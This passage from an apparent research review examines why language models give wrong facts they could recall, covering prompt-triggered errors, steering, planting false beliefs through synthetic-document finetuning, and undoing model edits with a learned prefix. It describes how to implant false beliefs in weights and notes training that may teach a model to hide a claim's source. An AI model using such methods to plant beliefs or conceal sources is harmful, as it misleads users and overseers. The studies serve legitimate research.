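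$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A model encodes fact *f* if it is right more than half the time on at least one of the tasks in *E*<sub>f</sub>, which resemble the text it learned from. It knows the fact only if it is right more than half the time on every question in *Q*<sub>f</sub>.

One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with bassist Bobby Paterson. The first encoding task gives the model the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and lets it continue. The second gives the same passage but ends with a question about the bassist's name. The four questions that test knowledge omit the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two reverse the question by asking which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.

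GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% (26–34% elsewhere in the paper) without thinking, which here means generating intermediate text before the answer. Small models failed to encode far more of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

Some gap between the two results follows from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding tasks but all four knowledge questions. If it passed each knowledge question for 95% of the facts, and its failures were independent, it would pass all four for only 81%.

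The failures were more common for rare facts and for questions that reversed the order of the source text. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, however, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed it.

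The reverse questions were no longer harder than the direct ones when models could choose from four answers, and for nine of the 13 models they were slightly easier. So a model may recognise a name that it cannot produce, as the results of *Inside-Out* also suggested.

The encoding tasks give a model far more help than an ordinary question does. The passages average 116 words, some of which might let a model work out an answer it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing facts that are hard to guess from the passage. On the mixture account, a Wikipedia passage also helps because it indicates that the text comes from an encyclopedia, where the right answer is most likely to appear. The 95–98% is therefore best read as what these models can produce under nearly ideal conditions.

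### Why an average can hide the effect of wording

Kim and colleagues found that paraphrases, instructions and decoding settings could turn most errors into right answers. But Calderon and colleagues compared questions that borrowed Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests after correcting for the number of tests.

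The results are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Calderon and colleagues compared how many facts a model got right under each wording. If 50 facts came out right only in Wikipedia's phrasing and 50 others only in conversational phrasing, the totals would be equal. Their threshold also ignored a right answer that appeared in one response out of eight, whereas one success anywhere was enough for Kim and colleagues. And since Kim and colleagues re-asked only questions that had gone wrong, any change from wrong to right counted, while changes in the other direction had no chance to appear. (Some researchers also argue that part of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored.)

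For finding learned errors, changes in individual answers matter more than overall accuracy. A model may be equally accurate under two wordings but still state an outdated height under one of them.

### Wrong answers after demonstrated knowledge

Kim and colleagues' rule would miss many cases of resurfacing because it discards every question the model first answers correctly. For example, GPT-4o would almost certainly answer the plain question about Mount Bartle Frere correctly, so the rule would discard it. Finding such errors requires starting with questions the model answers correctly and looking for prompts that make it answer them wrongly.

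*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, by asking each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. Each prompt began with three example questions and their answers. The paper took six right answers as proof that the model had the knowledge and six wrong ones as a sign that it lacked it. On TriviaQA, about two thirds of the questions got six right answers and 30% got six wrong ones. On Natural Questions, a harder collection, the shares were about 32% and 63%. Few questions in either collection got a mix of right and wrong answers.

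The researchers then took the questions that each model had answered correctly all six times and asked them again with new instructions. In some, they told the model to be accurate, and in others they imitated an ordinary request for help or a hesitant speaker. One, full of typos, described a hard test that a student called Bob only needed to pass. Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, the instructions and the collection.

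Llama had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt included the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate". Under a similar instruction, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. The wording of the instruction may not be the whole cause, because these prompts also contained only one example question, while the earlier ones had three.

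If the persona account is right, a careless-sounding prompt should bring out more errors. The story about Bob did produce more errors than the instructions to be truthful, for all three models on both collections, but the difference was modest. On Natural Questions, Llama's error rate on questions it could answer correctly was 13.9% after the story, 11.9% after the truthful instructions and 10.6% after the realistic ones. Most of the errors therefore seem to occur without any hint of carelessness in the prompt.

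Different kinds of prompts also did not reliably produce the same errors. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of errors by dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. For the same model under two kinds of instructions, the overlap was between 0.29 and 0.47. Between different models, it was only 0.09 to 0.16, even for questions that both models could answer. A list of what triggers errors in one model would therefore be a poor guide to what triggers them in another.

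The models gave some wrong answers with high certainty. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered the same question repeatedly. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, 9–43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer had certainty above the cut-off, depending on the model, the measure and the collection.

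These confident errors also recurred more than others did. When Mistral answered Natural Questions under two different realistic prompts, its confident errors, judged by token probability, had an average overlap of 41%, compared with 14% for random selections of the same number of errors. Learned errors should recur across prompts in this way. However, the comparison checks only whether the model was confidently wrong on the same questions, not whether it gave the same wrong answers, so a model that said "Arctic fox" under one prompt and "walrus" under another would count as a match.

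### Steering as a check on the labels

Six answers are weak evidence of what a model knows. If a model gave the right answer in one sample out of five on average, five samples would all miss it about a third of the time. Simhi and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on asking the question again.

They used steering, which means adding a vector to the network's activations, as Bigelow and colleagues did with character traits. From a set of training examples, they calculated the average activations *F* for correct answers and *H* for wrong ones. They then added the difference to the activations *E* that the model computed for a new question:

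$$E' = E + \alpha\,(F - H)$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. The researchers applied the push to the 48 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) whose activity best distinguished right from wrong answers. They found a separate direction for each type of error and tested it on questions they had not used to find it.

Because steering supplies no facts about the question, it should help mainly when the model has stored the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the models made despite demonstrated knowledge of the answer, and 5% to 7% of the errors where they seemed to have none. The difference appeared in every model and under every kind of instruction.

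This supports the labels for groups of questions, but not for each individual question. Steering left about four fifths of the errors despite knowledge uncorrected, so failing to correct a particular answer doesn't mean that the knowledge is missing. It also corrected some errors where the models supposedly lacked the knowledge, either by luck or because the six attempts had failed to detect it. The two groups also differed in more than storage, because a different prompt had already led the model to answer the questions behind the errors despite knowledge correctly. A fairly small change might therefore have been enough to correct those errors. Steering shows that the model could readily produce the right answer in many of these cases, but not where or how the network stored it.

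### Known facts that a model fails to combine

A model can also answer two simple questions correctly and then give an answer that conflicts with both. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that broadly fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. One question described a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate the theory of special relativity, and asked the model to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The model may wrongly choose Einstein because the question mentions special relativity, despite the "not".

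The researchers tested four model families, each at a low and a high level of thinking. When the prompt gave only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When it also included both scientists' profiles, the error rates fell to 3.4% at most, and to zero in six of the eight settings. The models could evidently make the comparison when given the facts.

Two separate questions tested whether the model had the facts in memory, one about the candidate ruled out by the decisive fact and one about the right candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low thinking level, answered both correctly for 76% of the scientist pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Across the eight settings, 36% to 80% of errors occurred even though the model had answered both questions correctly. Cases where it got both wrong never accounted for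 more than 5.5% of errors.

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a relative of the mixture account, in which a prompt activates cue-task pairs, each weighted according to how often it occurred in training. They prove that a wrong pair will outweigh the correct one if it is common enough. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two. It therefore leaves open the main question, whether a model really gives so little weight to the decisive words.

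Hu and colleagues also found that models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, that models favour common names. The result held in every setting, with fame estimated from Wikipedia page views, page length and links. GPT-5.2 at its high thinking level chose wrongly in 8.2% of the cases where the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the others. The researchers suggest that the errors come from specific associations, such as the link between a person and an institution or award. They did not measure how often those associations occur in training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural.

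A second set of 500 questions described everyday situations in which an obvious choice conflicts with a stated constraint, like the familiar puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. These questions did not require remembering facts about people. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Neither set consists of equivalent prompts. Choosing between two scientists requires a comparison that the separate questions don't, and many of these errors may therefore be mistakes in reasoning. But they show that testing a model on one fact at a time will not reveal every wrong statement it makes when a task requires several facts together.

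### What thinking recovers

More computation before the answer often helps a model recall facts, even those that need no reasoning. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to think before they answer recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know. The share of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded but still could not recall fell to 11–12%.

The researchers considered three explanations. They favoured the idea that the intermediate text brings up related details that make the stored answer easier to reach. For example, a model trying to remember where Oasis first played might start by writing about the band's early years in Manchester. A second explanation is that thinking makes the answers more varied, which gives the model more chances of being right once. That should also have made its answers less consistent, but the models trained to think were more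 consistently right. The third is that thinking lets a model deduce the answer from other facts. That should also have helped with facts the model had not encoded, but it recovered at most 20% of those.

The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but indirect. A model that hasn't stored one fact about Oasis probably lacks others too, so deduction would also work less well for missing facts. The benefit also depended on the model. Telling Gemma 3 to reason step by step made it more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right consistently.

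Results on the scientist questions were also mixed. More thinking reduced Claude's errors from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%. Gemini's rate rose from 2.5% to 3.2%, a change small enough to be chance. Calderon and colleagues note that thinking kept their models from recalling some facts they could otherwise recall. The same may have happened when OpenAI's o1 gave the old height of Mount Bartle Frere.

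### Whether the wrong answer was learned

These four studies provide good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer when the right one is available. They don't show that the wrong answer was a learned error, because the researchers scored each answer by whether it matched the correct one. For example, a model might give the right height for a mountain under 5 of 30 paraphrases. Under the other 25, it might say "1,622 metres" every time or give 25 different wrong heights. The question is a semantic illusion in both cases, but only the repeated figure looks like something the model learned.

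A learned error can also fall into either of the classes that Kim and colleagues use for hallucinations. If the training text contained both an outdated figure and its correction, the model will probably give the correction under some paraphrase, and the error will count as a semantic illusion. If the training text contained a false claim and nothing to contradict it, the model may repeat the claim under every wording, and the error will count as a confabulation. But a model that had learned nothing and invented a different wrong answer each time would get the same label, because the definition doesn't require the wrong answers to agree. If the instructions allow "I don't know", a learned error might even be classed as expressed uncertainty.

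Simhi and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They suggest that when a model lacks the right knowledge, a confident error may come from "memorizing incorrect information" or from inventing something plausible. The errors they found in models that did have the right knowledge are no easier to trace. Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific, and the same answer could have come from either of two causes. The model may have learned the claim from an inaccurate page, or a common association may have overridden a rarer fact, since most of the best-known ocean trenches are in the Pacific.

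The choice of questions makes the inference even weaker for outdated facts. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that change over time, and Kim and colleagues excluded some questions that depended on recent changes. This was sensible, since it is hard to say which answer is right when a fact changes, but it removed many of the cases in which a model is most likely to have learned a wrong answer that used to be correct.

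Recording the wrong answers would help identify learned errors, because a learned error tends to come back as the same value. The researchers could do part of this with answers they have already collected. But a match between a wrong answer and an old document would not prove that the document caused the error, because few outsiders know what a commercial model was trained on. Researchers can establish the origin much more easily when they have put the false claim into the training data themselves.

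## Experiments that plant a false claim

Researchers make up a false claim, train a model on text that contains it, and compare the model's answers before and after this extra training. If the model recommends baking cakes at 450°F only after the extra training, the planted text is almost certainly the cause. The researchers also know what the documents said about the claim and when the model was trained on them, so they can trace which prompts lead the model to repeat it.

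### Writing a false claim into the weights

A common way to plant an error is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to plant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta.

For each claim, the researchers began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description gave the claim a history and addressed awkward consequences, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for specific documents of each kind, and wrote and revised them. The researchers trained the chat model to predict this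 text token by token, as in pretraining. The standard run used 40,000 documents about the claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The claims fell into four classes, according to how strongly the model's existing knowledge contradicted them:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad government in December 2024 quickly failed |
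| Events before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

For comparison, the researchers tried two other methods. One asserted the claim in a system prompt, the operator's instructions that a model reads before the user's question. The other edited selected weights directly and mostly failed to produce a coherent belief.

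### Using the claim without being asked about it

Slocum and colleagues use "belief" to mean that a model behaves as though a claim were true. Their overall measure, belief depth, covers whether a model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent true statements.

The related tasks tested the claim indirectly. For instance, a model that had learned the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each reply was consistent with the false claim or with the truth.

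Both the finetuned models and the models with a persuasive system prompt used most of the claims in these tasks, though egregious claims had less effect on practical work such as coding. Some claims affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The training documents were all in English, but the finetuned models gave the planted answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

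A claim spread further when the documents were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but models trained on varied documents used the claim much more in indirect tasks. Answers to direct questions are therefore little guide to how far an error has spread into a model's other answers. A misconception that turns up in recipes, textbooks and forum posts probably spreads further than one that many websites have copied from a single page.

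The researchers discarded replies that the judge found ambiguous, so the scores are not failure rates in the sense used here. If 48 of 100 replies fit the false claim, 12 fit the truth and 40 were unclear, the score would be 80%, although the error appeared in only 48% of the replies. The results for events after the cutoff need particular care because the real events were surprising, and even the original model often treated the false versions as plausible. The original model also refused to answer about half of the direct questions about these events, compared with 20% for the finetuned models.

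### Two laws of gravity in one model

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would defend a planted claim by telling them "You were just finetuned on something false" and asking them to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in the finetuned models but substantially in models that had been given the claim in a system prompt. In another test, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns. The finetuned models usually maintained the claim and often tried to convince the other model with details from the planted documents.

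One model behaved differently depending on the task. Its training documents had replaced Newton's law of gravity, on the left, with the formula on the right:

$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^3}$$

Here *F* is the force between masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> at distance *r*, and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance divides the force by four under the real law and by eight under the false one. The model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating this law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false.

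The extra training had evidently not erased the real law. A tester who began with the critique could reasonably have concluded that the model would get the physics right, and the error would then have reappeared in the first calculation. The order affects only what the tester concludes along the way, since the same weights would produce both answers in either order.

These prompts are not equivalent, because asking what is wrong with a text strongly hints that something is. But the hint did not expose every planted claim. The model trained on the false Kansas result answered that the amendment had passed, and then received a similar request. It made a confused objection about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. A model that had only read the claim in its system prompt replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

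The difference probably comes from how much true text contradicted each claim. The inverse square law appears in many textbooks, while the Kansas vote was one recent event among many. On the mixture account, a request for criticism suggests text about misconceptions, where the inverse cube law would be the mistake. Physics problems look more like the planted documents, which routinely used that law. Slocum and colleagues did not trace either answer through the network, so this is only a plausible explanation.

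The gravity model fits a wider pattern, in which asking for a critique greatly reduced belief in egregious claims but had less effect on plausible ones. Egregious claims also did badly when the prompt fully described both the false world and the real one and asked which was correct. If this carries over to ordinary errors, an error that doesn't conflict with a well-learned truth should show up under almost any direct question. The errors most likely to go unnoticed are those that do conflict with one, because the model gives the true answer under many prompts.

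### Longer reasoning and outside evidence

Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the planted claims. Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position on a claim while reasoning in no more than 10% of cases. These changes were usually towards the truth for egregious claims and away from it for plausible ones.

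In one reply about cakes, Qwen mentioned that 350°F is common advice but chose 450°F. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 mentioned the correct height of Mount Bartle Frere but then gave the old one. Reasoning can produce both answers without leading the model to prefer the correct one.

Detailed evidence in the prompt had a much stronger effect. When a simulated web search returned a description of the real facts, the finetuned models often abandoned the planted claim. But a search result that supported the false claim shifted the original model toward it by a similar amount. The models were apparently following whatever the search returned, so a correction obtained this way is weak evidence of what remains in the weights.

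### What probes found after planting

To measure the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the network's activations to separate true statements from false ones, using general facts unrelated to the planted claims. They then applied the probe to each planted claim and the fact it had replaced. Except for the most egregious claims, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false.

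The probe did the same for many claims that the model had only read in a system prompt, even though the model abandoned those beliefs when challenged. Such a probe may therefore detect what a model currently treats as true, which may differ from what it would say under another prompt. When the researchers added the warning about false finetuning, the probe's readings shifted more for the claims from system prompts than for the finetuned ones.

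A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained probes to separate the false claims from true statements, each time holding out one topic and testing on it. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe may detect a planted claim because of how the planted documents were worded, not because the model doubted the claim. Words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" appeared far more often in those documents than in ordinary web pages, and the successful probe relied partly on features related to how normal something seems. Models asked whether they held any surprising beliefs often named the planted claim. An ordinary error, such as an outdated height copied from an old brochure, would not be presented as surprising.

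### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues also tested documents marked as false. They added a warning at the top of every document, in some runs with a list of the specific details that were wrong. Another version carried the label "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief only in egregious claims. When asked, the model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy from the warnings, but it still learned the plausible claims from them.

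*Negation Neglect*, a paper from May 2026, reports that belief in fabricated claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after finetuning on documents that labelled the claims false. Without the labels, belief rose to 92.4%, so the labels prevented only about 4% of the increase.

One likely reason is that training rewards a model for predicting each token. Even if a document opens with a warning that the rest is false, the model must still learn to predict hundreds of tokens that assert the claim. These results suggest that the model mostly doesn't learn to restrict the claim to text that follows a warning, though it could in principle do so, as the mixture account allows.

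Teaching the model to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with a system prompt that described the false world, stated that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the system prompt, the model no longer stated the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

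A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contained the claim, so the model could have predicted the replies by copying from it while storing little or nothing. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer warnings also summarised the claim and did not protect the model. The format also mattered, since the same instruction to pretend gave only partial protection when it was placed at the top of documents instead of in conversations.

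These results raise the possibility that a web page in ordinary training text might teach a myth by retelling it at length, even under the heading "False". However, many fact checks deny a claim in the same sentence that states it, which may have a different effect from the warnings that Slocum and colleagues put at the top.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how reliable the source seemed. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and found no clear effect on belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Overall, these results are mild evidence against the idea that models discount claims from careless sources, which the persona account of Joshi and colleagues might suggest. The evidence is only mild because all the planted documents agreed,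 and reliability may matter more when good and bad sources disagree.

### How much text it takes

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (roughly one to five million tokens), and adding more increased belief most for egregious claims. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set many times worked nearly as well as using more distinct documents. For one egregious claim, about a supposed habit among programmers, belief was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with 2,000 repeated to give the same amount of training.

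The best predictor of how successfully training planted a false claim was the probability the original model gave the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most measures, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's ratings of how plausible the claims seemed were weaker predictors. So an error that already has some probability is easier to strengthen by training, as well as easier to bring out with a prompt.

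Much less text can disturb a model's answers to other questions. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single short text in each experiment, using 1,320 texts in total. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". One text made odd claims about hurricanes and ended by saying that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

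After learning that text, a model also used "vermilion" for the colours of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it with the score

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid X)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid X)}\right]$$

where *X* ranges over prompts on the same general theme, such as colours. A score of 10 means that the keyword became, on average, ten times as likely. Because the score is a ratio, it can be large while the error remains rare. A keyword that goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but would hardly ever appear in an answer.

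Priming was strong when the model had assigned the keyword a low probability in its original text before training. If that probability was below about 0.001, the text usually caused priming, and above that level it caused very little. The pattern held for Google's PaLM 2 as well as for Gemma and Llama. It was already clear after a model had seen a text three times, at a rate of once every 160 training examples.

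This makes the source of a wrong answer harder to trace. No document claimed that polluted water is vermilion, so searching the training text for that claim would find no match. The effect was much weaker across themes, so a text about a colour had little influence on answers about countries or jobs.

Sun and colleagues reduced the effect in two ways. The first was to rewrite a text so that intermediate ideas led up to its surprising keyword. This cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by half in Gemma and Llama. Because the rewritten text kept its meaning, the result supports the view that surprise is a cause of priming. The second was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes from training. This cut the median priming score in PaLM 2 by 96%, while the model retained the text. Retaining a text and leaking it into other answers therefore seem to depend on partly different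 weight changes, although the researchers could not explain why.

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained had a similar problem. One had learned a false account of the trial results and approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and could bring up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this. So did starting each planted document with a short marker that the model saw but did not have to predict. The model then volunteered the claim mainly after the marker, but still repeated it when asked about the topic.

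### False claims supplied in the prompt

A false claim in the prompt normally affects a model's answers only while it remains there. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to treat such a claim as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about many false claims. A system prompt before each document stated its claim in a special field. After training, they put a new claim in that field, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

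The belief rate here is the share of replies that act on the claim without mentioning the field or the system prompt. For claims that had not appeared in training, this rate was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 other claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added roughly 0.1.

Part of the rise came from the model no longer citing the prompt as its source. In a smaller run, the original model agreed with the supplied claim in 30% of replies, but only 8% of replies did so without citing the prompt. A reader who sees an unattributed false statement therefore can't tell whether it came from the weights or from instructions the reader can't see.

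The model also abandoned a claim more often when it had read it in the prompt than when it had been finetuned on that particular claim. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by having a simulated user question each answer and then say that authoritative sources contradicted it. Extra training that rewarded the prompted model for using a claim without citing it helped somewhat, but Sutradhar and Roger caution that this may have taught the model to hide the source without changing how much it believed the claim.

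The researchers also checked whether the network internally represented the claims as false. Using a refined version of the logit lens, they counted how often terms such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the middle layers. These terms were common when the original model processed a false claim, but not when the newly trained model processed one in the special field. This suggests that the new model did not represent the claim as false, although it could have done so in a form that the word count missed.

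The learning rate, which controls how much each training example changes the weights, can affect whether the same documents teach an error tied to one context or one that appears more widely. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model became more likely to state a claim only when the prompt supplied it. At the two higher rates, it also stated the claim when the prompt did not.

### How planted errors differ from ordinary ones

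In the main experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half of the finetuning documents asserted the false claim, and this finetuning was the last training the model received. Errors from pretraining come from false text scattered among trillions of tokens, often alongside text that contradicts it, and developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. Ordinary errors should therefore be weaker than planted ones and depend more on the prompt.

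The planted documents were also unusually consistent. Slocum and colleagues found that whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more than whether they were realistic. Real sources often disagree, as they do about the height of Mount Bartle Frere. Planting a false law of gravity comes closer to this situation than planting a claim that nothing contradicts, but it set a small amount of recent false text against an enormous body of older true text, while the mountain's two heights are far more evenly matched.

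Finetuning on a false claim can also damage a model beyond that claim. When Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models could tell real people, places and things from fictional ones, those finetuned on a single false claim had lost much of the original model's ability to do so. This broader loss may partly explain why they defend the planted claim. Slocum and colleagues found that planted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones, both in several open model families of up to 72 billion parameters and in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series.

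To study a case closer to the mountain's, researchers could scatter a few mentions of both heights through a model's pretraining text, in known proportions, and then train the model as an assistant. They could then ask for the height both directly and as an entry in a table of Australian states. If the old figure appeared more often in the table than in direct answers, they could vary its share of the pretraining text, or the kinds of page that contained it, and see which change removed the difference.

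## Experiments that correct a model and then ask again

A developer who finds a model giving the old height of Mount Bartle Frere can try to correct that fact without training a new model. Model editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Unlearning uses further training or weight changes to remove chosen information. Both often do well on standard tests, but researchers have found several ways to bring the earlier answer back.

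### How an edit changes the weights

The most common editing methods change MLP layers that causal tracing has linked to recalling facts. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain the steps using the French actress Danielle Darrieux as an example. A model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit should change this to "English".

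The editing software records the activations *k* that enter a chosen layer at the last token of her name. It then searches for the output *m* that this layer would have to produce for the model to answer "English". Finally, it looks for a change Δ to the layer's weights *W* that turns *k* into *m*. For *n* edited facts and *u* facts that should stay the same, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert$$

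The first sum is small when the model gives the new answers for the edited facts, and the second is small when it keeps its old answers for the other facts. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The formula only covers the activations that the edited prompts produce. The edit may have little effect on a prompt that produces different activations at the same token, and it leaves any trace of the old answer elsewhere in the network unchanged.

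Unlearning methods vary more. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update to make the target text less likely. Other methods train the model on random answers, or lower the probability of the old answer relative to the original model. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats editing and unlearning as one problem with different targets, where editing moves the model towards a corrected answer and unlearning moves it towards a neutral one. Both penalise changes to everything else.

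### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually give an edit three scores, and *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three. Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. The paraphrase score measures whether it gives that answer to a few rewordings of the prompt, and the neighbourhood score measures whether its other answers stay the same.

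Efficacy means different things in the two most popular test sets. In zsRE, the model has to produce the new answer, while in CounterFact the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. An edit that left the old height of Mount Bartle Frere with a probability of 49% and the new one with 51% would therefore count as a success in CounterFact, although the model would still give the old height in almost half its answers at a temperature of 1.

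### Edits that ignore the rest of the sentence

Liu and colleagues suspected that edits merely link a name to a new answer. To test this, they edited Llama 3 8B either with plain statements or with negated ones, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". They then tested it with both kinds of prompt. With MEMIT, a widely used editing method, the new answer appeared this often on a version of CounterFact:

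| Edited with | Tested with | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| "... is English" | "... is" | 98.2% |
| "... is English" | "... is not" | 69.4% |
| "... is not English" | "... is not" | 97.8% |
| "... is not English" | "... is" | 81.5% |

These models process text from left to right, which helps to explain the pattern. The activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", so the edit promotes "English" equally strongly in both cases. Any correction for the "not" has to happen later in the network.

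The 69.4% may exaggerate the problem. A French actress's mother tongue is not English, so an unedited model might also complete the negated sentence with "English", and the main results include no unedited model for comparison. The last row is more convincing, because an unedited model would normally output "French" there.

Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on four sets of facts and concluded that all nine collapse on all four. That conclusion is too strong for one set, Wiki-Counterfact, where edited Llama models gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts. The edits were also less effective on that set, where the models gave the new answer to 65–78% of plain prompts.

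In a second test, the researchers turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true, a question any user might ask. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT, had produced the new answer for 93.4% of the facts, but its true-or-false judgements agreed with the edit only 37.3% of the time. A judgement of "false" doesn't prove that the model would have named the old answer, and the edits may have made it worse at judging statements in general. Still, the gap resembles the case of the false law of gravity, which a finetuned model used in physics problems but rejected when asked for a critique.

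### A learned prefix that restores the earlier answer

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, looked for an input that would undo many edits at once. Their method, MEMENTO, leaves the edited weights unchanged and puts the same learned prefix in front of every question. The prefix consists of 16 lists of numbers like those that represent tokens inside the model, but they don't have to match real words. Training adjusts the numbers until the edited model tends to return to its earlier answers, while limiting the effect on unrelated text.

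The experiments used facts from CounterFact, five editing methods and three models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Each prefix was trained on 1,000 facts and tested on 1,000 others. The edits scored 0.85–0.97 for efficacy. With the prefix, the edited models returned to their pre-edit top prediction for 80.07% of the held-out facts on average, with a range of 72% to 86% across combinations of model and method. Prefixes trained on one editing method also worked on models edited with another.

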